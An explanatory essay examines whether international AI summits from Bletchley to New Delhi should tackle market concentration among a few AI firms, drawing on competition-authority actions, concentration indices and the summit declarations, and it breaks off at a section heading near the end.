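# Should international AI summits tackle market concentration among a few AI firms?

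## What competition authorities warned of in 2024, and what a summit can do about it

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. In artificial intelligence, it varies across layers of the industry. Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips in data centres, and cloud companies rent out much of that capacity. A few firms build foundation models, the large, broadly trained models that other products are built on, and many more sell applications that use them. One firm can supply nearly all the chips while dozens compete to sell chatbots, so a single concentration figure for the whole AI market means little.

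Governments have discussed AI at international summits in Bletchley Park, England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), and another is due in Geneva in 2027. The summits usually end in a non-binding declaration. The Paris declaration listed market concentration among the things to avoid, but the New Delhi declaration left it out. Whether summits should return to the subject depends partly on how concentrated the AI market is, and partly on what competition authorities, the public bodies that enforce antitrust law, already do about it.

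### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market. Suppose four firms sell cloud computing in some country, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, it rises to 3,400. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. The US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treated any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

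The broadest recent figures for AI come from the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. The panel found several steps in the supply chain where a single provider has 80% or more of the world market. The Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures leading-edge chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs AI chips. In high-bandwidth memory, cloud provision and access to foundation models through an API (the interface other software uses to call a model), the three largest providers together hold over 60%.

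A provider with 80% of a market puts the index at 6,400 or more, whatever its rivals hold, so the chip layer is highly concentrated by the American standard. A top-three share of 60% does not settle whether cloud and model access are too, because three firms with 20% each contribute only 1,200 to the index, while a split of 50%, 5% and 5% contributes 2,550.

The panel also measured concentration by country. In 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and everyone else 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. This differs from market concentration, because a country can hold three-quarters of the computing power and still have twenty firms competing within it. Breaking up the largest of those firms would not move any chips abroad. Summit delegates can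 easily confuse the two kinds of concentration, since most come from countries that share the remaining 10%.

### Why a few firms, and where rivals get in

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the cost of a foundation model into a large fixed sum for pre-training, a smaller fixed sum for fine-tuning the model to each use, and a low running cost for each answer. The average cost per user falls as the number of users grows, because the fixed costs are spread over more people. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing that Google needed to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. That comes to $130 each over one million users, and $1.30 each over 100 million. A newcomer with few customers must charge more or lose money. A single model can also edit copy, check code and plan holidays, so its owner can spread the training cost over many industries.

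In the fifteen years before Korinek and Vipra's paper, spending on compute for frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, roughly tripled every year. A market can support only as many developers as can cover their training costs from customers' payments, net of running costs. In a hypothetical market, those net payments cover the training costs of nine developers today. If the payments double each year while training costs triple, they will cover only four developers after two years. Korinek and Vipra did not claim to know whether payments or training costs would grow faster.

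The competition authorities' main worry is "tipping", as happened with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Those platforms competed fiercely, often at a loss, until a shake-out left one or a few with monopoly profits. Foundation models have some of the same features, including scale economies and users who dislike switching. Network effects are weaker, because one person's chatbot does not improve much when a neighbour signs up. But AI labs have a feedback loop that platforms lacked. A lab with a better internal model can use it to write code and so build the next model sooner. This loop is more than a theoretical worry, since AI now writes most of the leading labs' code.

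In 2024 the authorities observed rivalry among AI firms. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead in September 2023. A year later 14 companies had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. In a public contest where users compared answers blind, OpenAI's best model had about a 52% chance of beating Google's. OpenAI had also cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in under 18 months. This is good evidence that anyone with enough money could enter the model market, but weaker evidence that the market would stay open, because many observers thought prices barely covered running costs, which would leave too little to repay the cost of training. Such a price war is consistent with either a healthy market or one approaching a shake-out.

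Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt, may be a more lasting check. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave away its Llama models partly because the first version was too weak to sell and partly because Meta's income came from advertising. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and trail the leaders by some months. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index (Sebastian Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). American companies use such models because they are cheap and easy to customise. A congressional report from November includes Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among its examples (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

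Market shares based on revenue miss most of this competition, because a free model earns nothing and so has no share. But free models compete only with other models. Anyone who downloads one still needs chips and usually a cloud account to run it. The competition could also weaken, because the committee chairs behind the congressional report want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Free weights can also carry restrictions. Meta's licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which kept the model from rival social networks.

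### The joint statement

On 23 July 2024, the European Commission, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the US Department of Justice and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned of three risks in their *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*.

One risk is concentrated control of key inputs. Chips, compute, large datasets and specialist staff are scarce, and the firms that have them could exploit the scarcity or steer later development to their own advantage. The chip figures above support this concern most clearly, though a large market share does not by itself prove exploitation.

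Another risk is that firms already strong in digital markets will extend that strength into AI. A company that owns a search engine, an office suite or a messaging service controls a channel through which AI reaches people. It can put its own assistant there and keep others out, even if they are better.

The agencies' remaining worry was about partnerships and investments between large firms and newcomers. They accepted that some of these do no harm, but feared that major firms could use others to "undermine or coopt competitive threats". Korinek and Vipra reproduce end-2023 spending shares that give OpenAI 39% of the generative AI market and Microsoft, its largest investor, 30%. Together they contribute 2,421 points to the concentration index if counted as separate firms, and 4,761 if counted as one. Almost half the measured concentration therefore depends on whether Microsoft's stake amounts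 to control, which market statistics cannot settle.

The agencies set three principles to address these risks. Fair dealing means that firms with market power should not use tactics that shut others out. Interoperability means that AI products and their inputs should work with one another, and the agencies promised to scrutinise any claim that this requires sacrificing privacy or security. Choice means that customers should be able to leave a supplier, and that firms should not use investments in newcomers to get around merger law. The principles do not specify how large a market share is too large or which contract terms are exclusionary, and the agencies expected competition questions in AI to depend on the facts of each case.

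The agencies also insisted that their decisions would "always remain sovereign and independent". Legal powers differ between the three jurisdictions, and they promised only to share their understanding of the issues and to use their own powers where appropriate. The CMA noted on the same day that signing did not alter its merger reviews of AI partnerships. So the joint statement imposed no duty on any company and set up no procedure for joint cases. It depended on the people in those posts, and by February 2025 three of its four signatories (Margrethe Vestager in Brussels, Jonathan Kanter and Lina Khan in Washington) had left office.

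### What the agencies have done since

In the United States the most substantial result was a study of partnerships. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to hand over information about three deals: Microsoft's $13.75 billion investment in OpenAI, and Amazon's $8 billion and Google's $2.55 billion investments in Anthropic. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the FTC staff's report, found that the cloud companies received equity, shares of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud, which the report describes as circular spending. In return they got discounted computing, while the investors gained access to sensitive technical and financial information that they could use to build competing products.

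This is detailed evidence of how a partnership could lock a developer in, but not that any did so unlawfully. The staff did not assess illegality and described their work as neither a formal legal nor a formal economic analysis. All five commissioners voted to release the report, but Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). He became the FTC's chair days later. That August, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman, still described the report's significance as uncertain. In September 2026 the FTC was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but over risks to consumers (Deutscher, 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*). The Department of Justice had also looked into Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up whose software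 makes better use of AI chips. Nvidia completed the purchase in December 2024.

The CMA examined one partnership in more depth but found that it had no jurisdiction to review it. British merger law recognises three levels of control over a company: material influence over its policy, de facto control of its policy, and full legal control. The CMA can review a move from a lower level to a higher one. It began to look at Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, after OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within days, events in which Microsoft may have played an important part. In its March 2025 decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 and still held "a high level" of it, but had not gained de facto control. Because the level of control had not changed, the CMA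 could not review the partnership as a merger.

The CMA added that its decision did not mean it had found no competition concerns. *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*, a BBC report, said critics linked the outcome to a changed political climate. In January 2025, ministers had replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon UK. The timing is suggestive, but the CMA also had a documented reason. Microsoft had loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing that same month, which made OpenAI less dependent on it. In a separate case, the CMA found that Google lacked even material influence over Anthropic, largely because the supply and distribution agreements were not exclusive, according to the law firm Weil.

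British regulators have since turned from partnerships to Microsoft's own products. *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) reports that the CMA is investigating whether to give the company "strategic market status", which would let the CMA set rules for its conduct, and that AI is among the issues respondents have raised. *Microsoft's AI Subscription Prices Probed by UK Regulator* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes another British inquiry, into whether Microsoft misled customers about subscription prices. That inquiry is about consumer protection, and a finding against Microsoft would not change market shares.

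The European Commission has used the strongest tools. In October 2025 Meta barred rival general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's business interface, leaving only Meta AI. After the Commission objected, Meta let the rivals back in March 2026 for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to the ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days or risk fines of up to 10% of annual turnover (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). This was the Commission's first interim antitrust order since 2019, according to The Straits Times (*EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). The order runs until the investigation ends or June 2029 at the latest.

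Meta said it would appeal, complaining that "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" would get for free a service that European businesses pay for (quoted in Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint has some merit, because the order is meant to protect competition between AI assistants but may well help the market leader most. The Commission answers that smaller companies can still challenge incumbents at this stage, and that a final ruling might come too late to save them.

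On 25 June 2026, the Commission also took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act as "gatekeepers", platforms so important that special duties apply to them (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Neither meets the Act's numerical thresholds, so the Commission relied on switching costs, long-held market positions, and the companies' AI tools and partnerships, which it considered a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission had a draft decision by early October and planned to adopt it in November. Once designated, a company has six months to comply.

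The binding steps described here all come from one of the three jurisdictions and apply to distribution and the cloud. None covers lithography, chip manufacture or chip design, where single providers hold 80% or more of the market.

### What a summit could add

A competition authority can compel a company to produce internal documents, forbid a merger, order a change of conduct and impose a fine, and a court can review its decisions. An AI summit has none of these powers, so no summit declaration could have reopened WhatsApp within a week. A summit produces a voluntary text, and it can gather pledges of money, as the Paris summit did for public-interest AI (data, tools and models funded to serve the public).

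A good argument against using summits starts from that difference. Cases about market power need confidential evidence and a chance for the company to reply, and a gathering of leaders offers neither. If ministers jointly declared that a named firm was too powerful, its lawyers could later claim that the authority had prejudged the case. A summit text also needs the consent of the governments that host the largest firms, so it would probably contain only a sentence on the subject, weaker than what the agencies signed in 2024. Governments might then cite that sentence instead of acting.

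The argument for a summit role is that competition law mostly punishes the abuse of a strong position and polices mergers. A firm that grows large because its fixed cost per unit (F/q) falls with every new customer has broken no rule. If scale economies are the main cause of concentration, as Korinek and Vipra suggest they may become, enforcement addresses only part of the problem. They mention public funding of computing for university researchers, and free public access to training data, as ways to make entry and research cheaper. These measures cost money and need no finding of guilt, so they suit a summit better than an antitrust agency. It is unclear whether the sums could ever be large enough to matter beside a single investment of $13.75 billion.

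Summits also reach more countries than the agencies, which cover only three jurisdictions. The agencies wrote that the risks, if they materialise, will probably cross borders. UN trade officials, cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, say that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. Businesses in those countries use the same cloud services and AI models, but their competition authorities are often too small to take on the suppliers.

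The competition authorities of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Commission) already cover some of what an AI summit might take up. They have held their own meetings on digital markets since 2021. They discussed generative AI in Tokyo in November 2023 and issued a communiqué on competition in AI in Rome in October 2024. The communiqué covers much the same risks as the joint statement, including control of key inputs and the use of algorithms to collude on prices, and both include choice and interoperability among their principles. These meetings bring together the officials who run the cases, and a general declaration on fair competition from an AI summit would add little to their work.

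India and China are outside both the joint statement and the G7, but both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that the chipmaker Nvidia had broken the country's anti-monopoly law. The announcement came during trade talks with Washington, which made it hard to separate competition policy from the trade dispute.

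## Bletchley 2023 and Paris 2025: from omission to a line in the declaration

### An agenda about frontier AI

The UK government hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and set the agenda beforehand. Its guidance, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), limited discussion to frontier AI and two kinds of danger. The first was misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The second was loss of control, in which advanced systems stop following the intentions of the people responsible for them.

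The guidance defined AI safety as the prevention of harms from AI, including economic harms, so market concentration could have qualified. The hosts kept it off the agenda because they wanted a small meeting of around 100 participants and thought existing international bodies and national governments could better handle the wider risks to society. They also did not want to duplicate work at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7.

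This was a reasonable position on competition, because the CMA had already published a report on foundation models and the G7 competition authorities were about to discuss generative AI in Tokyo. But the wider risks the hosts named were misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation. They did not list market concentration there either, so they did not assign it to anyone else.

A week before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published a discussion paper for delegates, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, that covered market concentration. The government described it as informing the discussions without representing its policy (UK government, 2023). A short section on market power describes high training costs and early leads that widen, partly because the leader can train on its users' data. The paper predicts that this will reduce innovation and consumer choice. It also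 expects people to lose some say over their personal data, which it links to surveillance and "an erosion of democratic norms". Just before that section, the paper warns that intense competition can lead developers to spend too little on safety, but it gives no advice on how to weigh that risk against those of market concentration.

Some delegates raised the subject themselves. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants discussed "the risks of market concentration and the potential challenges of monopolisation". The remark is part of one sentence at the end of a passage on skills and infrastructure. The summary also lists eight more ambitious ideas for later summits, such as putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing and requiring off-switches in critical infrastructure, but none concerns competition. *AI Safety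 Summit 2023* (2023), the chairs' notes from the first day's roundtables, records that the scientists' group warned about "the concentration of power we have seen with the internet".

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), endorsed by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, contains nothing on competition or market concentration. Neither do the three texts from the Seoul summit of May 2024, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full. The closest they come is a ministerial commitment to make "AI-related resources" easier for small firms, start-ups and universities to obtain. Cheaper access to computing or data could help new firms enter the market, but the ministers presented the commitment as a way to encourage innovation and did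 not specify which resources they meant or who would pay.

### The critics of Bletchley

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners criticised it in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* lists Amnesty International, the British and American trade union federations, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute among the signatories. Their main complaint was that the summit shut out the workers and communities that AI already affected, and dwelt on remote dangers from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules".

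That last complaint is about regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they regulate. This is different from a complaint about market shares, because even thirty firms could capture a regulator if they agreed on what they wanted. Only one line of the letter touches on market concentration itself, saying that small businesses and artists lose out while "a handful of big tech companies" grow more powerful.

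Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute's executive director, made the fuller argument inside the summit, to government leaders and company executives. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) objected to an assumption she had heard throughout the discussions, that larger scale means more capable AI. Each increase in scale raises demand for inputs that few companies control, and she named Nvidia in chips and Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the cloud. She thought the resulting concentration was bad for innovation, national security and democracy. It also created single points of failure, a danger that the heads of the US securities regulator and the Bank of England had raised for the financial system.

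The speech was too short to set out evidence for all of these harms, and Kak did not ask the summit for any particular competition measure. She mentioned that the Biden administration had already encouraged the FTC to consider new rules on competition in AI. She was one of very few civil society voices present, and she asked for broader membership at the later meetings in Korea and France, which she hoped would be "designed to contest, rather than reinforce, concentration of power".

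Three of the four companies she named had leaders there that day, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Their agreement with governments was about testing new models for safety. Kak welcomed the momentum behind independent testing but called the voluntary consensus fragile until legislators wrote it into law.

### Three words in Paris

More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, compared with about 150 people at Bletchley. France and India co-chaired the summit, and its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) (the Paris Statement) mentioned market concentration.

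The line on market concentration appears in the third of the declaration's six priorities, "Making innovation in AI thrive". The signatories proposed to do this by creating the right conditions for AI's development and "avoiding market concentration". The rest of the sentence concerns industrial recovery and development. The priority therefore presents concentration as an obstacle to innovation and industry, and omits the harms to consumers and democratic life that the British discussion paper and Kak had described. Under this wording, a government could claim to be avoiding concentration by suing a dominant firm or by subsidising a domestic rival.

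To deliver on the priorities, the signatories announced a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, reported discussing AI's energy use and welcomed an observatory on the subject, and called for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. None of these three measures enforces the line on market concentration. The signatories did not define the term, specify whether it covers chips, cloud or models, or assign any task to competition authorities. They acknowledged more than half a dozen international initiatives on AI, but not the joint statement of July 2024, which would have given the line some content.

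Critics of the text objected to other omissions. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published a draft dated 30 January, quotes Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, who thought the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". Bradley was complaining that it offered nothing concrete on technical research or government testing, but his remark applies equally to the line on competition.

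The line suited the hosts partly because France's AI companies are challengers, so competition policy also serves its industrial policy. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to present France as Europe's leader in AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, and announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, added a European total of €200 billion, three-quarters of it pledged by companies and investors. Macron spoke of "diversifying the market" in the same sentence as "developing our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe".

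This does not make the concern insincere, and a subsidised challenger can reduce concentration. Suppose three firms each hold 30% of a model market and a fourth holds 10%, giving a concentration index of 2,800. If a new European firm takes three percentage points from each of the three leaders, the index falls to 2,368, a real improvement but still far above the American threshold of 1,800. In chips, concentration could rise, because most of what European investors spend on them will probably go to Nvidia.

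### Current AI

The public-interest platform, the part of the Paris Statement that came with funding, seems to be the organisation that launched on 11 February 2025 as Current AI. The Statement lists nine founding governments: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The MacArthur Foundation's launch announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists the same countries but with Switzerland in place of India. Current AI's core partners also include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google and Salesforce.

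Current AI started with $400 million and aimed for $2.5 billion over five years. Martin Tisné, its founder and France's envoy for public-interest AI, thought the market "could go either way", towards a few firms with proprietary models or towards open models. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, reports that Tisné saw data rather than computing power as the bottleneck for public-interest projects. Governments hold health and administrative records that are not on the internet, and a small model trained on them might serve a hospital or a ministry well. Tisné's view is plausible for the projects he had in mind, but focusing on data also steers the fund away from chips and cloud computing, where a few suppliers hold the largest shares.

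By July 2026 the fund had secured just over $400 million in commitments, including €100 million from France, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. On these figures it had come little closer to its target in 17 months. It had awarded its first grants a month earlier, giving four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon a total of $3.2 million, less than 1% of the commitments. The grants pay for datasets in more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data within their territory, and ways to audit AI systems.

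Current AI had also worked with the Indian government's language unit to make Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. In Geneva that July it launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations assembled in seven weeks, each contributing a part such as a model, safety tools or computing power. One of the ten was Mozilla, which had signed the critical letter before Bletchley. The fund had also agreed with the Japanese company Sakana AI to build open tools for the Japanese language and for communities that the large models serve poorly.

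It is unclear whether such a fund could offset the position of the largest firms when one of them helps to pay for it. Harvard's Ash Center argues that investment in public AI should help make governments independent of market actors whose interests may conflict with theirs. Having Google as a core partner seems at odds with that aim. However, the terms are much milder than those of the cloud partnerships that the FTC studied. Ayah Bdeir, Current AI's chief executive, calls the backers funders, "not investors", and they expect no return. Bdeir also openly criticises large firms for building multilingual models "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context".

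A donor can still benefit without giving any instructions. If Current AI pays for an open dataset in Hausa or Quechua, Google can train on it too, and has far more computing power to do so than a start-up in Lagos or Lima. Open data lowers the cost of entry for everyone but may be worth most to the firms that already have the other resources they need. The tools that keep data under a community's control avoid this problem but help fewer new developers.

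The fund's size is a greater obstacle than its donors. Google's training run for Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. If training costs have tripled each year since, one comparable run would cost about $3.5 billion in 2026, more than Current AI hopes to raise in five years. Bdeir rejects the comparison, saying, "Scale is not always the measure." That is right for a farmer who needs advice in a language that commercial models handle badly. But market concentration is a measure of relative scale, so it won't change until a chatbot wins many users from the leaders.

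### The American and British refusals

Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the Paris Statement, including China and India. The United States, home to most leading AI companies, and Britain, which hosted the first summit, did not. The available evidence suggests they declined for reasons other than the statement's line on market concentration.

Britain explained twice why it did not sign the declaration, and did not mention competition either time. At the time, a government spokesperson told the BBC that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with hard questions of national security. In July, Twycross (2025), a minister replying to a question from the House of Lords, repeated this almost word for word. She added that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other summit agreements, on sustainability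 and cybersecurity.

Some observers found the explanation thin. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, though the suspicion was natural because Bradley had suggested beforehand that Britain should strongly consider staying out if the Americans did. But if Britain refused to sign in order to protect its alliance with the Trump administration, the refusal would show no particular view of market concentration.

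The United States gave no formal reason. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Transformer had predicted trouble over much the same words before the summit. Neither mentions market concentration as a sticking point. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and complained that European data protection rules burden small companies. The complaint about data protection is an argument about competition, but it is directed at regulators instead of large firms.

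The phrase was in the draft of 30 January. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which put the text before member states on 7 February, still included it. The sentence changed by at most a comma between the leaked draft and the signed version, so any attempt to remove the phrase failed. This is weak evidence of American or British opinion, because a government that does not intend to sign has no need to negotiate the wording. A year later, both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which omitted the phrase but also differed from the Paris text in other ways.

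Signing the declaration also does not prove much enthusiasm for tackling market concentration. The 61 signatories accepted three words on the subject that required nothing of them, whereas the British and American competition authorities had signed far more specific warnings less than seven months before Paris.

### What the AI companies did

The large AI companies had an obvious interest in market concentration. Before Bletchley, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published safety policies at the British government's request. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI then joined the session that agreed on safety testing. The companies were responding to what their hosts had asked, so their cooperation on testing is no evidence of their attitude to competition policy.

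Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". CSIS places his remark among complaints that leaders had neglected the growing risks of frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group worried about those risks, went further and urged countries not to sign the Paris Statement. Amodei's remark is weak evidence of corporate hostility to the statement, because a company can want a stronger text on safety whatever its view on market concentration.

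Google came closest to taking a side, by funding Current AI. The French president was promoting the fund as a way to diversify the market, so Google's contribution is hard to call opposition. It is also weak evidence of support, since the projects pose little threat to Google's business and the association helps its reputation. OpenAI's link was more distant. Fidji Simo, a member of its board, publicly backed Current AI, but as chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart.

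The AI Action Summit's list of signatories includes some non-governmental bodies and one AI company, Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The four large developers are absent. We would need to know that the organisers invited them to sign before calling this a refusal. Evidence of opposition would be a public statement against the phrase, a lobbying letter or a negotiator's account of pressure to delete it. Silence is harder to interpret, because a company might have disliked the phrase but ignored it since it threatened no merger, contract or product.

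## New Delhi and the UN in 2026: wider access in place of competition

### The declaration and its Charter

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, as endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration contains neither "market concentration" nor "competition".

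The endorsers come closest to addressing market concentration under the heading "Democratizing AI Resources", where they recognise the importance of more affordable access to AI resources, so that every country can develop and use AI for its citizens. Elsewhere they favour open-source applications "where appropriate" and want fewer structural barriers to research infrastructure. A dominant supplier could help with much of this. If a large cloud company halved its prices in Kenya, AI would become more affordable there, and the company would probably take customers from smaller rivals.

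The endorsers also "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they describe as a voluntary and non-binding framework to promote access to basic AI resources and support local innovation. In UN practice, taking note of a document expresses neither approval nor disapproval. Endorsing the declaration therefore does not oblige any government to pay for computing power, share a model or change its competition law.

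A working group of more than 30 countries prepared the Charter under Saurabh Garg, a senior Indian civil servant. In the Carnegie India podcast *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?*, Singh and Garg (2026) discuss the concerns that emerged, including the uneven concentration of compute and dependence on outside platforms. So concentration came up before the New Delhi summit, mainly as a gap between countries. The group also proposed MAITRI, a platform for sharing compute, data and models.

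India already favoured wider access as the remedy for concentration at least three months before it hosted the summit. The foreword to the Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) describes the concentration of compute, data and models among "a few global players" as a critical challenge. It proposes spreading AI's benefits through the national AI programme, and that passage doesn't mention limiting the global players.

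### Why the United States endorsed it

No public evidence shows that dropping the Paris phrase won American support. The revised draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), has almost the same wording as the final text and does not mention competition. If American negotiators had such a phrase removed, they did so before that date, and no known account of the talks describes it.

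The New Delhi text also differs from the Paris Statement in other ways that Washington would have liked. It omits the words that had troubled American officials in Paris, such as "diversity" and "environment", though it has a section on energy efficiency. Because so much changed at once, nobody can attribute the endorsement to any single change.

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) links the endorsement to the voluntary, non-binding terms. That fits what Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, told the summit: "We totally reject global governance of AI." A host who wants many endorsers also has reason to avoid contentious wording, even if nobody objects to it.

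Wider access also suited American trade policy. Kratsios urged countries to build "sovereign" AI on American technology, and his government offered new export financing for American chips, cloud services and models. The White House included exports in the title of *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A declaration in favour of affordable AI helps promote those exports, while a warning about dominant suppliers would have made promoting them awkward. Washington therefore had a motive to prefer the text it got, but this does not show that it asked for anything.

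Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its explanation in Paris that it wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more on national security. The New Delhi text has a section on secure AI but hardly any practical detail on governance.

### The critics and the case for access

Amba Kak, who had spoken against concentration at Bletchley, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She also told reporters that American support showed the agenda to be "AI-industry approved", according to the newspaper Dawn. Her description of the promises is accurate, but American support is weaker evidence of industry approval than she suggests. Cuba, Iran and Russia endorsed the same text, which was apparently vague enough for almost any government to accept.

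Her institute, AI Now, had anticipated this. A month before the summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the work on "democratization" could either challenge the few firms that hold compute and data or offer only a harmless promise of access. They pointed to India's digital payments system, which runs on an open protocol. Its supporters promoted it as an alternative to the big technology companies, yet Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe now dominate it.

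Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, criticised the summit more than its declaration. From the photographs, he said, "you'd think the summit was exclusively about Silicon Valley's Impact in India". He then praised the "real hunger" for open-source AI that he had seen away from the cameras. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both remarks. Nolan, rather than Surman, wrote that the declaration "sidestepped" concentration.

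Surman's colleague Linda Griffin was more direct, writing in Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) that market concentration "remained an elephant in the room" although most people there agreed that a few companies should not control AI. She thought opponents of regulation had stretched their case against AI rules to cover competition enforcement. Computer Weekly reported her question about whether compliance costs or the market power of a few large firms is more likely to kill a start-up. Mozilla develops open-source software and would gain from the policies it recommends, but her question is a fair one for governments that say they care about start-ups.

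Open source may not help as much as Mozilla hopes. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, note that the declaration makes no concrete commitment to open source. They also fear that small countries will build open datasets and software in good faith and the largest firms will then use them for free, as could happen with Current AI's datasets. Their remedies include licences that require users to give something back, in money or shared infrastructure, and a possible levy on AI companies to support libraries and archives.

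Developing countries still have good reasons to put access first. The Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) welcomed the declaration because the long-run economic gains from a general-purpose technology come from its spread through the economy. A hospital can benefit from AI without any change in who makes it. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and saved thousands from preventable blindness, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The programme worked because an existing care network could treat the people it identified, so a health ministry may gain more from additional clinics than from another cloud supplier.

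Brookings researchers argue that most countries could not build every layer of AI themselves. They therefore recommend that governments work out where they depend on others, diversify their suppliers and insist on systems that work together.

But access partly depends on competition, because suppliers with market power can charge more. Suppose a ministry has $1 million for eye scans at $2 each, enough for 500,000 scans. If a second supplier brings the price down to $1, the same budget covers a million. A declaration that promotes affordability but ignores market power leaves out one of the things that determine the price.

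### The UN panel, the fund and the Dialogue

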